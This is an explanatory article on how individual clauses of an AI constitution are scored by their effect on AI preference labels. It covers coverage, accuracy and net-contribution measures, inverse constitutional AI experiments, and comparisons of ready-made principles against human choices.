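# Scoring individual constitution clauses by their effect on AI preference labels

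## What does it mean to score a constitution clause?

A constitution is a written list of rules that guides a language model when it judges or revises responses during AI training. Each rule is a clause, though many papers call it a principle. A model given such a list can do labelling that would otherwise take tens of thousands of human judgements, and anyone can inspect the list. Scoring a clause means measuring what that one rule contributes to the labels. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) introduced the method at the company Anthropic in *Constitutional AI*, and said they chose their clauses in a "fairly ad hoc" way. Members of the public have since drafted clauses too. Most of these clauses sound reasonable on their own, but a designer can learn very little from that about whether they affect the labels.

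### How AI labels train a model

Scoring a clause starts with preference pairs, each of which is a prompt with two candidate responses. The choice of the better response is a human label if a person makes it, and an AI label if a language model, called an AI judge, makes it. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the older method, uses human labels to train a preference model, which assigns a number to any response. The assistant is then trained to produce responses that get high numbers.

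Bai and colleagues kept this method but replaced the human labels for harmlessness with AI labels. In the first phase, which used no preference pairs, a model answered a prompt that was likely to provoke something harmful, criticised its answer in light of a randomly drawn clause, and rewrote it. The researchers then fine-tuned a model on the rewritten answers. In the second phase, the fine-tuned model produced two responses to each prompt, and an AI judge received the conversation, one clause phrased as a question, and the two responses as options (A) and (B). One clause asked for the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The researchers took the probability the judge gave each option, scaled the two to sum to one, and used the result as the label.

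The label was therefore a fraction, and Bai and colleagues found that training on fractions produced a much better model than training on zeros and ones. A clause can move a label from 0.55 to 0.70, which changes the training signal but not which response wins. A score based only on which response wins would not reflect this change.

For each comparison, the judge was given one of 16 clauses, drawn at random. It labelled 182,831 pairs for harmlessness, or about 11,400 per clause. The researchers mixed these with 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, trained a preference model on the mixture, and ran reinforcement learning against it. Each clause was therefore used to label about 3.6% of the preference model's training comparisons. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2023) describes the same scheme for Claude models, in which the model "does not look at every principle every time" but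 is given each one many times during training.

Later work often gives the judge the whole list of clauses at once. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024), which infers principles that might explain existing labels, puts every clause into one prompt and instructs the judge to follow the rules that apply. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) does the same.

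The two arrangements give a clause quite different kinds of influence. Suppose there are $K$ clauses, that clause $k$ on its own leads the judge to give response A the probability $p_k$, and that $\bar p$ is the average over all the clauses. Under random drawing, the expected label is just $\bar p$, and removing clause $k$ moves it by

$$\frac{\bar p - p_k}{K-1}.$$

Suppose the judge reads one clause drawn at random from 16. If 15 of them leave its label at 0.5 and the last moves it to 1, removing the last clause only lowers the expected label from about 0.53 to 0.50. The effect isn't limited in this way when the judge reads the full list. One clause might then determine the label by itself, or it might have no effect because another clause already favors the same response.

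### Agreement, influence and effects on the trained model

Most published scores measure agreement with human labels. Researchers have an AI judge apply the clause to pairs that people have already labelled, then count the matches. Bai and colleagues tested how well their judges recognised the better response in 438 comparisons with known answers, but they did not count matches for individual clauses.

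A clause's agreement with preference labels is a correlation. Findeis and colleagues stress that a principle can match people's choices well without anyone having used it to choose, and that several quite different lists of principles may fit the same data equally well. A clause also scores well if it reproduces a bias in the labels, such as a taste for long answers. *Inverse Constitutional AI* was partly a tool for finding such biases in human labels. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) goes further and argues against treating human judgements as ground truth at all, since some may reflect no settled view. For constitutions, it offers an argument and a proposed test but no results.

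A researcher can also score a clause by its influence on the AI labels, whether or not it brings them closer to human ones. This involves labeling the same pairs with and without the clause (a clause ablation) and counting the differences, which requires no human labels. This count can differ a lot from an agreement score because changes can cancel out. If removing a clause flips ten labels in a hundred, five towards the human choice and five away from it, agreement stays the same even though the clause decided a tenth of the labels.

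A comparison by Findeis and colleagues shows the gap for whole constitutions. They drew test sets of 65 pairs from AlpacaEval, a collection of 648 pairs that four people each labelled. When asked only for the better response, GPT-4o agreed with the human majority on 72.6% of pairs. With a constitution, it agreed on 68.5%. The drop of about four points is somewhat more than the standard deviation of 3.2 points between runs with a constitution. Part of it may come from the prompt, which told the judge to choose at random where no rule applied, even though its own choices would have been better than random. The researchers then reversed every human label and extracted new constitutions from the reversed data. Agreement with the reversed labels was 26.9% without a constitution and 66.4% with one, so the constitutions must have changed at least 39% of the judge's labels. They had little effect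 on agreement with the original labels because the judge already shared most of the preferences behind those labels.

Developers usually care about the trained model, though, and the early evidence for how single clauses affect it is anecdotal. Bai and colleagues rewrote some clauses to discourage preachy or accusatory answers and reported that behaviour seemed to improve. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it had developed many of its principles by trial and error. It found that one broad clause about being harmless and ethical worked "remarkably well", while much longer and more specific ones tended to do worse. Neither account gives a figure for the effect of any one clause. A proper test requires retraining the model with the clause changed, and Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *C3AI*, say the effect of a specific principle is so hard to know because retraining is expensive. They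 instead scored each principle before training by its agreement with human choices, then checked after training whether the model followed it.

### Four measures, on twenty pairs

To compute an agreement score, let $y_i$ be the human label on pair $i$ out of $N$ pairs, either A or B. Let $v_i$ be the clause's vote, meaning the response that the AI judge picks when it applies that clause alone, or "not applicable" if the clause has no bearing on the pair. Write $n_+$ for the number of votes that match the human label and $n_-$ for the number that contradict it. Clifford and colleagues define the first two of these measures in this way, and Findeis and colleagues rank principles by the third:

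$$\text{coverage} = \frac{n_+ + n_-}{N}, \qquad \text{accuracy} = \frac{n_+}{n_+ + n_-}, \qquad \text{net contribution} = n_+ - n_-.$$

The fourth measure belongs to a whole constitution. Several clauses may apply to one pair and disagree, so something has to turn them into a single final label $\hat y_i$. That something is the executor: an AI judge that reads the full list, a majority vote, or some other rule. Reconstruction accuracy is the share of human labels that the executor gets right,

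$$\text{reconstruction accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[\hat y_i = y_i\right],$$

where the bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.

An invented example has 20 response pairs and three clauses. The labeler should choose the more polite response under the first clause, the longer one under the second, and the one that reveals less private information under the third. The responses differ in politeness in 16 pairs and in length in all 20, but only one pair involves privacy.

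| Clause | Applies to | Matches human label | Coverage | Accuracy | Net contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politeness | 16 | 12 | 80% | 75% | +8 |
| Length | 20 | 12 | 100% | 60% | +4 |
| Privacy | 1 | 1 | 5% | 100% | +1 |

By accuracy the order is privacy, politeness, length. By net contribution it is politeness, length, privacy. The clause at the top of one ranking is at the bottom of the other, and nobody has made a mistake. The measures are tied together by

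$$\text{net contribution} = N \times \text{coverage} \times (2 \times \text{accuracy} - 1),$$

and it follows that a clause can never have a net contribution larger than the number of pairs it applies to. The privacy clause has a perfect record here and +1 is the most it could possibly have got.

By default, Findeis and colleagues also drop any principle that applies to fewer than 10% of the pairs before they rank the rest. With 20 pairs, a clause must apply to at least two. The privacy clause applies to only one (5%), so this rule removes it regardless of its accuracy.

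Their own data give a decent statistical reason for the cutoff. On AlpacaEval, the principle "does not consider personal preferences" had an accuracy of 100% but a coverage of only 0.5%, or about three pairs. On two larger collections, where it applied to more pairs, its accuracy was 42.4% and 50.5%. Clifford and colleagues saw the same pattern on a larger scale. In one of their setups, the 30 selected principles averaged 88.0% accuracy on the pairs used to select them and 59.4% on fresh pairs. Half of those principles had applied to 0.4% or less of the original 520 pairs, or about two pairs at most, and a perfect score on two pairs is mostly luck. But a cutoff cannot distinguish a lucky clause from one meant for rare but serious cases, because the two look identical with so few pairs.

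Rankings by accuracy and by net votes (correct minus incorrect) can differ even when both clauses apply to many pairs. In Chatbot Arena data, where users choose between two anonymous models, a principle that favours numbered lists had 62.3% accuracy at 45.5% coverage. A principle that favours overly long responses had only 57.1% accuracy but applied to 97.1% of the 5,115 pairs. The long-response principle therefore had more net votes, roughly 700 compared with 570.

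Net contribution grows with the number of pairs, so it is hard to compare across datasets. *Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025), a toolkit for measuring the traits that feedback rewards, instead uses strength, which is coverage multiplied by Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement beyond chance. When chance agreement is one half, kappa equals $2 \times \text{accuracy} - 1$, and strength equals net contribution divided by the number of pairs. The politeness clause has a strength of 0.40, while the highest value for a real trait on Chatbot Arena was 0.17, for more structured formatting. Strength also depends on whose labels are in the data. In one comparison, a preference for more verbose answers had strengths of 0.30 and 0.32 on two sets of expert labels, and 0.37 on both sets of non-expert labels.

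To calculate reconstruction accuracy, suppose also that the length vote is right on three of the four pairs where politeness does not apply, and that the politeness vote is wrong on the privacy pair. The executor follows the most accurate clause that applies, a rule that Clifford and colleagues call priority vote. Privacy then settles one pair correctly, politeness settles 15 and gets 12 right, and length settles four and gets three right, for 16 out of 20, or 80%. Without the privacy clause, accuracy is 75%. An executor that always followed the length clause would get 60% with the same list of clauses.

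### Chance and the default judge

Random guessing between two responses matches the human label half the time, so an accuracy of 50% is uninformative, but one well below 50% means that people tend to choose against the clause. The *Feedback Forensics* toolkit tests whether each trait's result differs from chance, and uses a stricter threshold when it tests more traits. None of the results from the 20 invented pairs passes this test. Random guessing would match at least 12 of 16 labels about 4% of the time, which passes the usual 5% threshold for a single clause but fails once the threshold is adjusted for three. It would match at least 12 of 20 labels about a quarter of the time, and a single label half the time.

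The figure of 50% is also right only if the position of a response carries no information, because position affects AI judges' choices. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), judges saw each pair twice, with the order swapped. The largest of three PaLM 2 models from Google picked the same position both times in 18% of cases, and the smallest did so in 56%. If the human-preferred response comes first more often in a dataset, a judge that favours the first position will appear to have understood the clause. Kyrychenko and colleagues therefore randomised the order of the responses, while Clifford and colleagues included every pair in both orders.

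Chance is still a low baseline, because the default judge (the same AI judge with no constitution, asked only which response is better) typically agrees with people far more often than a coin flip would. GPT-4o, for example, agreed with them 72.6% of the time on AlpacaEval. But the default judge can also do worse than chance. Findeis and colleagues built a small test set from rules they meant to be neutral (cats over dogs, green over blue, lemon ice cream over raspberry), and GPT-3.5-Turbo without a constitution agreed with only 37.8% of the labels. With a constitution extracted from the data, it agreed with 86.7%, which is 37 points above chance and 49 above the default judge.

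Suppose the default judge matches the human labels on 14 of the 20 invented pairs: 12 of the 16 where the politeness clause applies, and two of the other four. Suppose also that it gets the privacy pair wrong. Now suppose the judge follows one clause wherever that clause applies, and its default preferences everywhere else. It matches 14 labels with the politeness clause, the same as before, 12 with the length clause, which is worse than with no constitution, and 15 with the privacy clause. Only the privacy clause, which the coverage cutoff excluded, improves on the default judge, but a difference of one pair is too small to base a decision on.

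A clause's score also depends heavily on whether the judge may answer "not applicable". Findeis and colleagues allowed it, although their prompt told the judge to vote on every rule even when unsure, which presumably raised coverage. Kyrychenko and colleagues used forced choice, in which the judge cannot abstain. Their judge, Llama-3-8B, picked one of two responses for each of 185 principles on each of 1,800 conversations, making 333,000 choices in all. Forced choice gives every clause 100% coverage, so a clause's accuracy combines the judge's choices on the pairs the clause is about with its choices on all the others.

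When a clause rarely applies, its forced-choice accuracy depends mostly on how the judge labels the pairs where it is irrelevant. The privacy clause is relevant to only one of the 20 pairs. If the judge flips a coin on the rest, the clause has an expected accuracy of 52.5% and looks useless. If the judge falls back on its default preferences instead, the same clause gets 75%, which is higher than the politeness clause's 70%. A forced-choice accuracy of, say, 65% is therefore hard to interpret without the default judge's accuracy on the same pairs, and it is not comparable with an accuracy that leaves out the pairs where the clause does not apply.

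## How does inverse constitutional AI find and score principles?

All of these measures need a clause to score, and so far somebody had to write it first. Inverse constitutional AI works in the other direction: it begins with a set of labels and looks for clauses that would reproduce them. Findeis and colleagues state the task as an optimisation problem. Let $p_o$ be the original labels on a set of preference pairs, and let $p_M(c)$ be the labels that an AI judge $M$ gives to the same pairs when it reads constitution $c$. The task is to find

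$$\arg\max_{c}\ \text{agreement}\left(p_o,\ p_M(c)\right) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |c| \le n,$$

where agreement is the share of pairs on which the two sets of labels match, and $n$ is the largest number of clauses that the constitution may have. Agreement is therefore reconstruction accuracy, with an AI judge that reads the whole list as the executor. The limit $n$ keeps the list short. Without it, one could write a separate clause for every pair and reproduce the labels perfectly, but the list would be no easier to understand than the data.

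### From labels to a ranked list

The algorithm has five steps. In the first, a language model receives one pair at a time, together with the human label, and proposes rules of at most ten words that might explain the choice. Each rule begins "Select the response that". The model normally does this twice for every pair, once with a neutral prompt and once with a prompt that describes the annotator as looking for bad responses and asks for rules that reward a bad trait. Findeis and colleagues added the second prompt because a single prompt rarely produced both kinds of rule, and real labels may well favor a bad trait such as wordiness. Many of the candidates are therefore wrong by design, and the later steps have to remove them.

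The second and third steps reduce duplication. An embedding model turns each candidate into a vector, k-means clustering groups similar vectors, and the algorithm keeps one random candidate from each group. The number of groups determines how many candidates the algorithm tests. The researchers warn against setting it too low, since the algorithm can then discard a good principle without scoring it.

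In the fourth step, an AI judge uses each surviving candidate principle to vote A, B or "None" on each pair, and the algorithm compares the votes with the human labels. To save money, the judge applies several candidates in one prompt. A language model's earlier answers in a list can influence its later ones, so a candidate's score could depend a little on which others share its prompt. Findeis and colleagues expected this effect to be smaller when the judge chooses between two responses, and considered their results reliable enough.

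The fifth step drops candidates that don't help reproduce the labels, applies the 10% coverage cutoff, and takes the top $n$ by net contribution. In most experiments $n$ was five. The researchers estimated that rerunning their main experiments would cost about $52 in fees to model providers.

The optimisation problem is to find the best list of clauses, but the algorithm scores each clause alone, on the assumption that the top few will work well together. Suppose two clauses both favour polite responses, in different words, and each has a net contribution of +8. A third has +4, all from pairs on which the other two do not vote. A two-clause constitution would then consist of the two politeness clauses, even though the second adds nothing to the first. An optional step groups the top candidates by wording and keeps the best one from each group, but this only helps when clauses that vote alike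 are also worded alike. One constitution from the AlpacaEval data contains both "includes redundant information" and "is overly verbose and repetitive".

### Known rules and reversed labels

Findeis and colleagues first tried the algorithm on labels whose rules they knew. They built sets of 30 pairs, ten for each of three rules, and used the January 2024 version of GPT-3.5-Turbo. On the set with neutral rules, such as preferring cats over dogs, the constitutions raised agreement far above the default judge's, as the previous section described. On a second set, the rules favoured truthful, helpful and polite answers. The default judge already matched all of those labels, and adding a constitution lowered agreement to 92.2%. When the researchers reversed the labels, the default judge matched none of them and the judge with a constitution matched 84.4%. These experiments test whether the method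 works at all, since the researchers tested the extracted rules on the same 30 pairs the algorithm had extracted them from.

The paper also seems to misstate the colour rule in its neutral set. Its text gives the rule as green over blue, but the best constitution for that set, which reproduced 96.7% of the labels, has two extracted clauses that favour blue. If the labels had favoured green, a judge following those clauses would have got all ten colour pairs wrong and scored at most 66.7%, so the labels probably favoured blue.

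The neutral set also gave a rough idea of how long a constitution should be. A one-clause constitution reproduced 52.2% of the labels, three clauses reproduced 75.0%, five 86.7% and ten 90.0%. Three clauses are enough in principle for three rules, but only if the algorithm produces one clause for each rule, and it often produced two for the same rule.

AlpacaEval was a harder test because the labels came from people and the researchers kept the test pairs separate. In each of six runs, they extracted a constitution from 65 pairs and tested it on 65 others. The May 2024 version of GPT-4o proposed the principles and then applied the finished list. Scores on the reversed labels averaged 66.4%, a gain of about 40 points, and ranged from 53.8% to 72.3% across runs. A rerun on the full dataset, with 324 pairs for extraction and 324 for testing, gave 61%, compared with 34% for the default judge.

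Inverting every answer from the default judge is a much simpler way to get the constitution's gain of 27 to 40 points. The inverted answers matched 72.3% of the reversed labels in the small test and would match about 66% in the large one, both higher than the constitution's figures. The constitution's five specific clauses about poor logic or missing detail recovered most of a pattern that a single clause, "select the worse response", might have captured.

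Findeis and colleagues suggest that so few clauses could change so many labels because rules that oppose the judge's usual preferences may bring out an "opposite persona". The judge would then also choose the worse response on pairs that no clause covers. They did not test this. If they are right, the clauses' net contributions will not add up to the constitution's full effect, because part of that effect does not belong to any single clause.

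The result also depended on the judge. With GPT-4o's constitutions, GPT-3.5-Turbo matched only 39.5% of the reversed labels, compared with 35.9% without a constitution. With one of the best constitutions, Claude 3 Opus matched 58.9% and Claude 3 Haiku 59.7%, compared with 70.0% for GPT-4o. Clifford and colleagues later separated the model that proposes principles, the model that votes with them and the executor, since each can change the outcome. All the judges in these experiments date from 2024, so the percentages may not carry over to a judge from 2026.

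### Two users and two groups

The same algorithm can describe one person's preferences. Findeis and colleagues picked two Chatbot Arena users with different preferences and extracted three clauses for each. Agreement with the first user's labels rose from 83.3% to 93.1%, and with the second user's from 88.9% to 94.4%. Neither constitution improved on the default judge when applied to the other user.

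However, the two users had labelled only 12 and 9 pairs, so the gains amount to about one label for the first user and half a label for the second. There was also no separate test set. Some of the clauses are hardly principles. Under one of them, the judge should prefer the response that "provides context about the word 'plagiarism'", which describes a single conversation. The researchers had asked for very specific rules and accepted the overfitting because they wanted to explain these labels, not predict new ones.

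To study groups, Findeis and colleagues used PRISM, a collection of conversations in which about 1,400 people from many countries compared language models. Earlier work on PRISM had found, without explaining why, that people born in one region ranked Mistral-7b unusually high and people born in another ranked Llama-2-7b unusually low. Findeis and colleagues took 30 pairs in which the first group had preferred Mistral-7b and 80 in which the second had rejected Llama-2-7b. For the first group, a constitution raised the AI judge's agreement with the group's labels from 58.3% to 77.2%, and its clauses mostly favored concise answers. For the second group, agreement rose from 57.1% to 61.5%, a gain of about one standard deviation between runs, and the clauses often favored more detail. With either constitution, the judge agreed with the other group's labels less often than the default judge did.

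The first group's constitution shows how a principle can fit the data without explaining it. The researchers chose 30 pairs that Mistral-7b had won, so any trait that set its answers apart from its rivals' would have scored well. If its answers were shorter, "select the concise response" would match the labels even if the group had preferred those answers for their content.

In another test, GPT-4o-mini extracted one constitution from 100 labels for helpfulness and one from 100 labels for harmlessness. Each beat the default judge on 1,000 new pairs of the same kind, but neither worked well on the other kind.

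### Long answers and numbered lists

In the largest experiment, the researchers looked for biases in human labels. GPT-4o-mini generated and tested 400 candidate principles on 1,000 pairs, half from PRISM and half from Chatbot Arena. The researchers then picked principles that seemed undesirable and ran the voting step again on about 13,000 pairs from three datasets. Each cell below gives accuracy, with coverage in brackets.

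| The principle favours responses that are... | PRISM (7,490 pairs) | Chatbot Arena (5,115) | AlpacaEval (648) |
|---|---|---|---|
| too long | 57.7% (96.9%) | 57.1% (97.1%) | 52.2% (80.4%) |
| laid out as a numbered list | 71.6% (17.7%) | 62.3% (45.5%) | 73.4% (12.2%) |
| shorter and better organised | 42.7% (94.6%) | 42.9% (95.5%) | 47.4% (98.6%) |
| too vague | 26.1% (23.1%) | 26.8% (9.6%) | 30.4% (15.7%) |
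| neutral at the cost of being informative | 58.0% (46.2%) | 40.8% (10.2%) | 50.0% (2.2%) |

A principle's score depends on the dataset. People preferred the longer response somewhat more often than not on Chatbot Arena and PRISM, even though PRISM's creators had told the models to keep answers short. The preference for numbered lists was stronger but applied to far fewer pairs. On PRISM, the length principle has a net contribution of about +1,120 and the list principle about +570. On AlpacaEval the order reverses, at about +23 for length and +37 for lists. The neutrality principle matched most of the relevant choices on PRISM, where many conversations concern contested subjects, but contradicted most of the relevant choices on Chatbot Arena.

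A principle's score can also change within a dataset. In the small AlpacaEval runs, "includes redundant information" came first in two of the three constitutions that the paper prints for the original labels. In the bias search, GPT-4o-mini applied a nearly identical principle, "contains redundant information", to all 648 pairs. It found the principle relevant to only 7.3% of them, about 47 pairs, and the principle's vote matched the human label on 44.7% of those. With these figures, the principle would have failed both parts of the filter. The change of judge and the small runs' sample of only 65 pairs may each explain some of the difference. Either way, first place in a short list was weak evidence about what the annotators liked.

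The search found no direct sign of social or cultural bias, but Findeis and colleagues warn against concluding that the data has none. Such biases tend to affect few pairs, and a method that favours broad coverage is likely to miss them.

### Scoring matters more than the other steps

The researchers removed or changed parts of the algorithm one at a time to see which ones matter, and ran each version six times. The figures are average agreement with the labels. GPT-3.5-Turbo was the judge for the three synthetic datasets, and GPT-4o was the judge for AlpacaEval.

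| Labels | Full algorithm | One neutral prompt | Five pairs per prompt | No removal of duplicates | No testing or filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral rules | 86.7% | 82.2% | 83.3% | 80.0% | 51.7% |
| Truthful, helpful, polite | 92.2% | 89.4% | 98.3% | 93.9% | 69.4% |
| The same, reversed | 84.4% | 62.8% | 69.4% | 83.9% | 31.1% |
| AlpacaEval, reversed | 66.4% | 65.9% | 72.1% | 70.0% | 40.8% |

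Dropping the testing and filtering steps lowered agreement by 23 to 53 points, far more than any other change, and left a constitution of random candidates. The drop makes sense because one of the two prompts that generate candidates asks for bad traits whatever the labels reward.

The other changes had mixed effects, and most of the differences were small compared with the variation between runs. Keeping duplicates lowered agreement on the neutral rules by about seven points, but the standard deviation was 17. On reversed AlpacaEval, keeping duplicates seemed to help a little. The researchers suggest that repeating a rule may help overcome a judge's resistance to it. If so, a second copy of a clause can have its own effect, even though its votes are identical to those of the first.

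Scoring the candidates therefore matters a great deal. But the ablation does not show whether net contribution is the right score, because it compares ranked clauses only with random ones, not with clauses ranked by accuracy or by their effect on the default judge.

### Limits on what a score means

A principle that correlates with the labels may not have influenced the annotators' choices. Two responses to the same prompt usually differ in length, tone, format and content at once, and the label only records which one won. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, describe this as a fundamental problem for any method that infers preferences from choices between complex options. A correlation can still be worth knowing about, because a model trained on a dataset where long answers usually win may learn to write long answers, regardless of why people chose them.

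Repeated runs on AlpacaEval, each with a different random sample, show roughly how much the extracted constitutions can differ. The best constitution on the original labels (72.3% test accuracy) favoured redundancy, detail, critical thinking and practical examples, while the worst (63.1%) favoured a neutral tone, correct spelling and a sense of personal experience. The gap between them is six labels out of 65 test pairs. Three of the six constitutions rewarded verbose or redundant answers, but one had a clause favouring concise ones. A principle may therefore be missing from the final list because another principle, which by chance gave similar labels, was chosen instead.

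A clause's effect is also hard to measure when the judge already agrees with the annotators. A clause such as "select the more helpful response" can have a high net contribution while changing almost none of the judge's labels. Findeis and colleagues therefore recommend the method mainly for preferences that a language model does not already have. This makes the method less useful for scoring an ordinary constitution, since most of its clauses describe responses that the model's developers have already trained it to prefer.

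### Other ways to find principles

Researchers have tried to improve on this method by changing how they find the principles, and some also changed the score. Timothy Kostolansky, working at the same time, reversed the order of the steps in his 2024 MIT thesis, also called *Inverse Constitutional AI*. He clustered the preference pairs first, then had GPT-4-Turbo write principles for each cluster from ten of its pairs. He scored the principles by GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy on 30 other pairs from the same cluster, forcing it to choose one response from each pair. Scoring within clusters removes the penalty for low coverage, because a principle about a rare subject only has to work in its own cluster.

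In practice the clusters grouped pairs by the subject of the conversation, not by the reason for the preference. On 5,000 pairs from Anthropic's harmlessness data, average accuracy ranged from 51.7% to 68.3%, depending on the settings. One cluster reached 83.3%, or 25 of 30 pairs, but that may well be luck. It was the best of ten clusters that averaged 67.0%, and if every cluster had a true accuracy of 67%, at least one of the ten would do this well about a third of the time. Kostolansky concluded that the approach had failed to extract a constitution.

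In his second experiment, he relabelled 10,000 pairs, half by a helpfulness principle and half by a harmlessness principle, and checked whether clustering would separate them. Clustering failed, with nearly every cluster containing a roughly even mix of the two. The principles often favoured the same response, and it is impossible to tell from such a label which principle produced it.

Findeis and colleagues describe a follow-up in which Kostolansky and Julian Manyika scored a principle by how much it raised the probability that the judge gave to the correct label, instead of counting votes. This score can register a clause that raises the probability from 0.55 to 0.70. It is less noisy than counting votes, but it requires access to the model's probabilities, which many commercial models do not provide. Kostolansky and Manyika used Llama-2-7b, a weak model compared with GPT-4o.

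In *Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment*, Henneking and Beger (2025) kept the voting and ranking steps but tried to improve the candidate principles. They noticed that the original algorithm often produced principles too narrow to be useful, such as one about the user's interest in a particular hot sauce. In their first version, the prompt asks for more general principles, and the algorithm keeps the candidate closest to the centre of each cluster instead of a random one. Their second version also groups the preference pairs before generating any principles. It subtracts the embedding of the rejected response from that of the chosen one, and clusters these differences separately for content, style and sentiment. It then gives the language model three similar pairs at once and asks for a principle that they share.

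| Labels (test pairs) | Original algorithm | First version | Second version | Irrelevant constitution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewritten by known principles (50) | 92.0% | 94.0% | 93.0% | 62.5% |
| UltraFeedback, clear differences only (500) | 71.2% | 73.8% | 76.2% | 46.95% |
| Anthropic harmlessness data (500) | 60.65% | 60.55% | 60.75% | 56.6% |

The only sizeable gain is five points on UltraFeedback, a dataset with numerical ratings. The researchers kept only pairs whose ratings differed by at least two points on a five-point scale. With 500 test pairs, each figure has a standard error of about two points, so the gain is plausible but not certain. Adding the ratings to the first version's prompt raised its score from 73.8% to 76.8%, which is at least as good as the result from the extra clustering. Scores on the harmlessness data did not change. The last column shows that a constitution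 about things like cats and dogs scored 56.6% on that data, so the extracted principles added about four points.

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, moved further from the original design. They also subtract the embedding of one response from that of the other, but then train a sparse autoencoder on the differences, without using the human labels. The autoencoder is a small neural network that describes each difference with a few features from a fixed list, here about four out of 32. A language model, GPT-5, looks at pairs with high values of a feature and describes it in words, such as "uses emojis". A second model applies that description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers discard the feature if the results do not correlate significantly with its values. They test whether people like a feature only after this check.

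The score is a regression coefficient. Let $y = 1$ mean that people preferred response A, let $z_j$ be the value of feature $j$ (positive if A has more of it), and let $\ell$ be the difference in word count. For each feature, Movva and colleagues fit

$$\Pr(y = 1) = \sigma\left(\alpha + \beta_j z_j + \gamma \ell\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, and $\alpha$ is a constant. The coefficient $\beta_j$ measures how the feature relates to people's choices among pairs with the same difference in length. The researchers convert it into a change in win rate.

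Net contribution does not control for length. A numbered list is often longer than a paragraph, so the list principle in the earlier table may have got some of its votes right only because people preferred longer responses. The regression suggests that format matters by itself. On data from LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), headings, lists and bold text raised a response's win rate by 19 points at equal length. But each regression includes only one feature besides length, so when two features tend to occur together, the estimated effect of one can still include some of the other's.

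A regression on all the features predicted human choices with an average AUC of 0.672 across seven datasets, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A reward model that the researchers fine-tuned on the labels reached 0.766, so the readable features captured roughly two-thirds of the reward model's improvement over chance. In the researchers' own comparison, the method found more than 1.5 times as many statistically significant preferences as inverse constitutional AI. One preference that inverse constitutional AI had missed was that LMArena users tended to vote against refusals, often in favour of unsafe answers. Refusing lowered a response's win rate by 31 points.

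Movva and colleagues then tested whether this preference affected training. They reversed the labels on the 1,000 LMArena pairs where the refusal feature was strongest and trained a reward model on the relabeled data. Its accuracy on a set of safety questions rose from 8.9% to 46.2% (chance is 25%), and its other scores barely changed. The experiment shows that the reward model had learned from people's votes against refusals, but it cannot establish why people voted that way.

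Even with length held constant, a coefficient can be misread. In the Community Alignment dataset, mentioning sustainability or eco-friendly options lowered a response's win rate by 34 points. Three-quarters of the annotators described themselves as centrist or left-leaning, so hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation. The researchers read the conversations and found that sustainability was mostly irrelevant to what users had asked. A clause favouring sustainable options would have scored very badly on these pairs, although few of them tested whether people wanted such advice when it was relevant.

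## Which ready-made principles agree best with human choices?

Another way to find good principles is to test existing rules against human labels. Kyrychenko and colleagues collected 495 rules, turned 185 of them into instructions for an AI judge, and measured how often each instruction led the judge to pick the response people had chosen.

| Source | Principles | Example: choose the response that... |
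|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's constitution | 58 | is "least threatening or aggressive" |
| Anthropic's later "Good for Humanity" rules | 9 | "promotes human welfare" |
| Public proposals with the most agreement | 20 | "is most honest" |
| Public proposals with the most disagreement | 20 | "is the least censored" |
| Ten broad values from a psychological theory | 10 | reflects independent thought and action |
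| Survey items based on the same theory | 57 | "helps the people dear to the user" |
| Descriptions of civil and toxic comments, from Jigsaw | 8 | includes a personal story |
| General instructions | 3 | "provides the better answer" |

The public proposals came from the Collective Constitutional AI project, which asked a representative sample of Americans to propose rules and vote on them. The researchers kept only the 20 proposals with the most support and the 20 with the least. They left out the constitution the project made from the proposals because the organisers had changed the public's wording.

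A language model then rewrote every rule in two steps. The survey item "It is important to him not to be humiliated" became "The assistant should never humiliate the user", and then "Choose the response that never humiliates the user". The researchers checked the results by hand, and 88.5% needed no changes. The 185 principles include duplicates. The one about threatening or aggressive responses appears under two sources with identical wording, and so does one about putting humanity's good before the assistant's interests.

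The judge, Llama-3-8B, received three worked examples before each choice. Each principle's score is a forced-choice accuracy, which the paper calls alignment. The researchers cut every response to 250 words, so the judge did not always receive the full response that people had judged.

The 1,800 conversations are divided equally among three objectives. The harmlessness set combines Anthropic's harmlessness data with PRISM conversations about values or controversial subjects. The helpfulness set combines Anthropic's helpfulness data with pairs of Reddit answers, where the "human choice" is the answer that users' votes favored. The general set combines other PRISM conversations with LMSYS, a collection of ordinary conversations with language models.

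### The highest and lowest scores

The average principle matched 57.8% of the human choices. The averages were 56.4% for harmlessness, 58.6% for helpfulness and 58.5% for general conversations. The paper names the best principles overall and for two of the objectives:

| Conversations | Choose the response that... | Score |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,800 | helps the user care for people close to them | 62.5% |
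| | meets every need of the user's loved ones | 62.4% |
| | helps the people dear to the user | 62.2% |
| Harmlessness (600) | respects the user's rights to work, education, healthcare and so on | 61.6% |
| | is most peaceful, ethical and respectful | 61.6% |
| | ensures the user's personal safety | 61.6% |
| Helpfulness (600) | provides the better answer | 68.5% |
| | is more helpful | 66.8% |
| | respects traditional culture or religion | 65.6% |

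The principles that agreed least with human choices were one against building a relationship with the user (51.1%), one against giving medical advice (51.3%) and one against giving financial advice (51.3%). The financial advice principle was among the public proposals that drew the most disagreement.

The top three principles overall are almost the same, and their high rank is surprising because few of the 1,800 conversations can have been about caring for the user's family. It is also surprising that the principle about traditional culture ranks third for helpfulness, since that data includes Reddit questions about physics and baking. These principles must have matched human choices mostly on conversations that had little to do with them. Perhaps the phrase "helps the user" led the judge to favor the more helpful answer.

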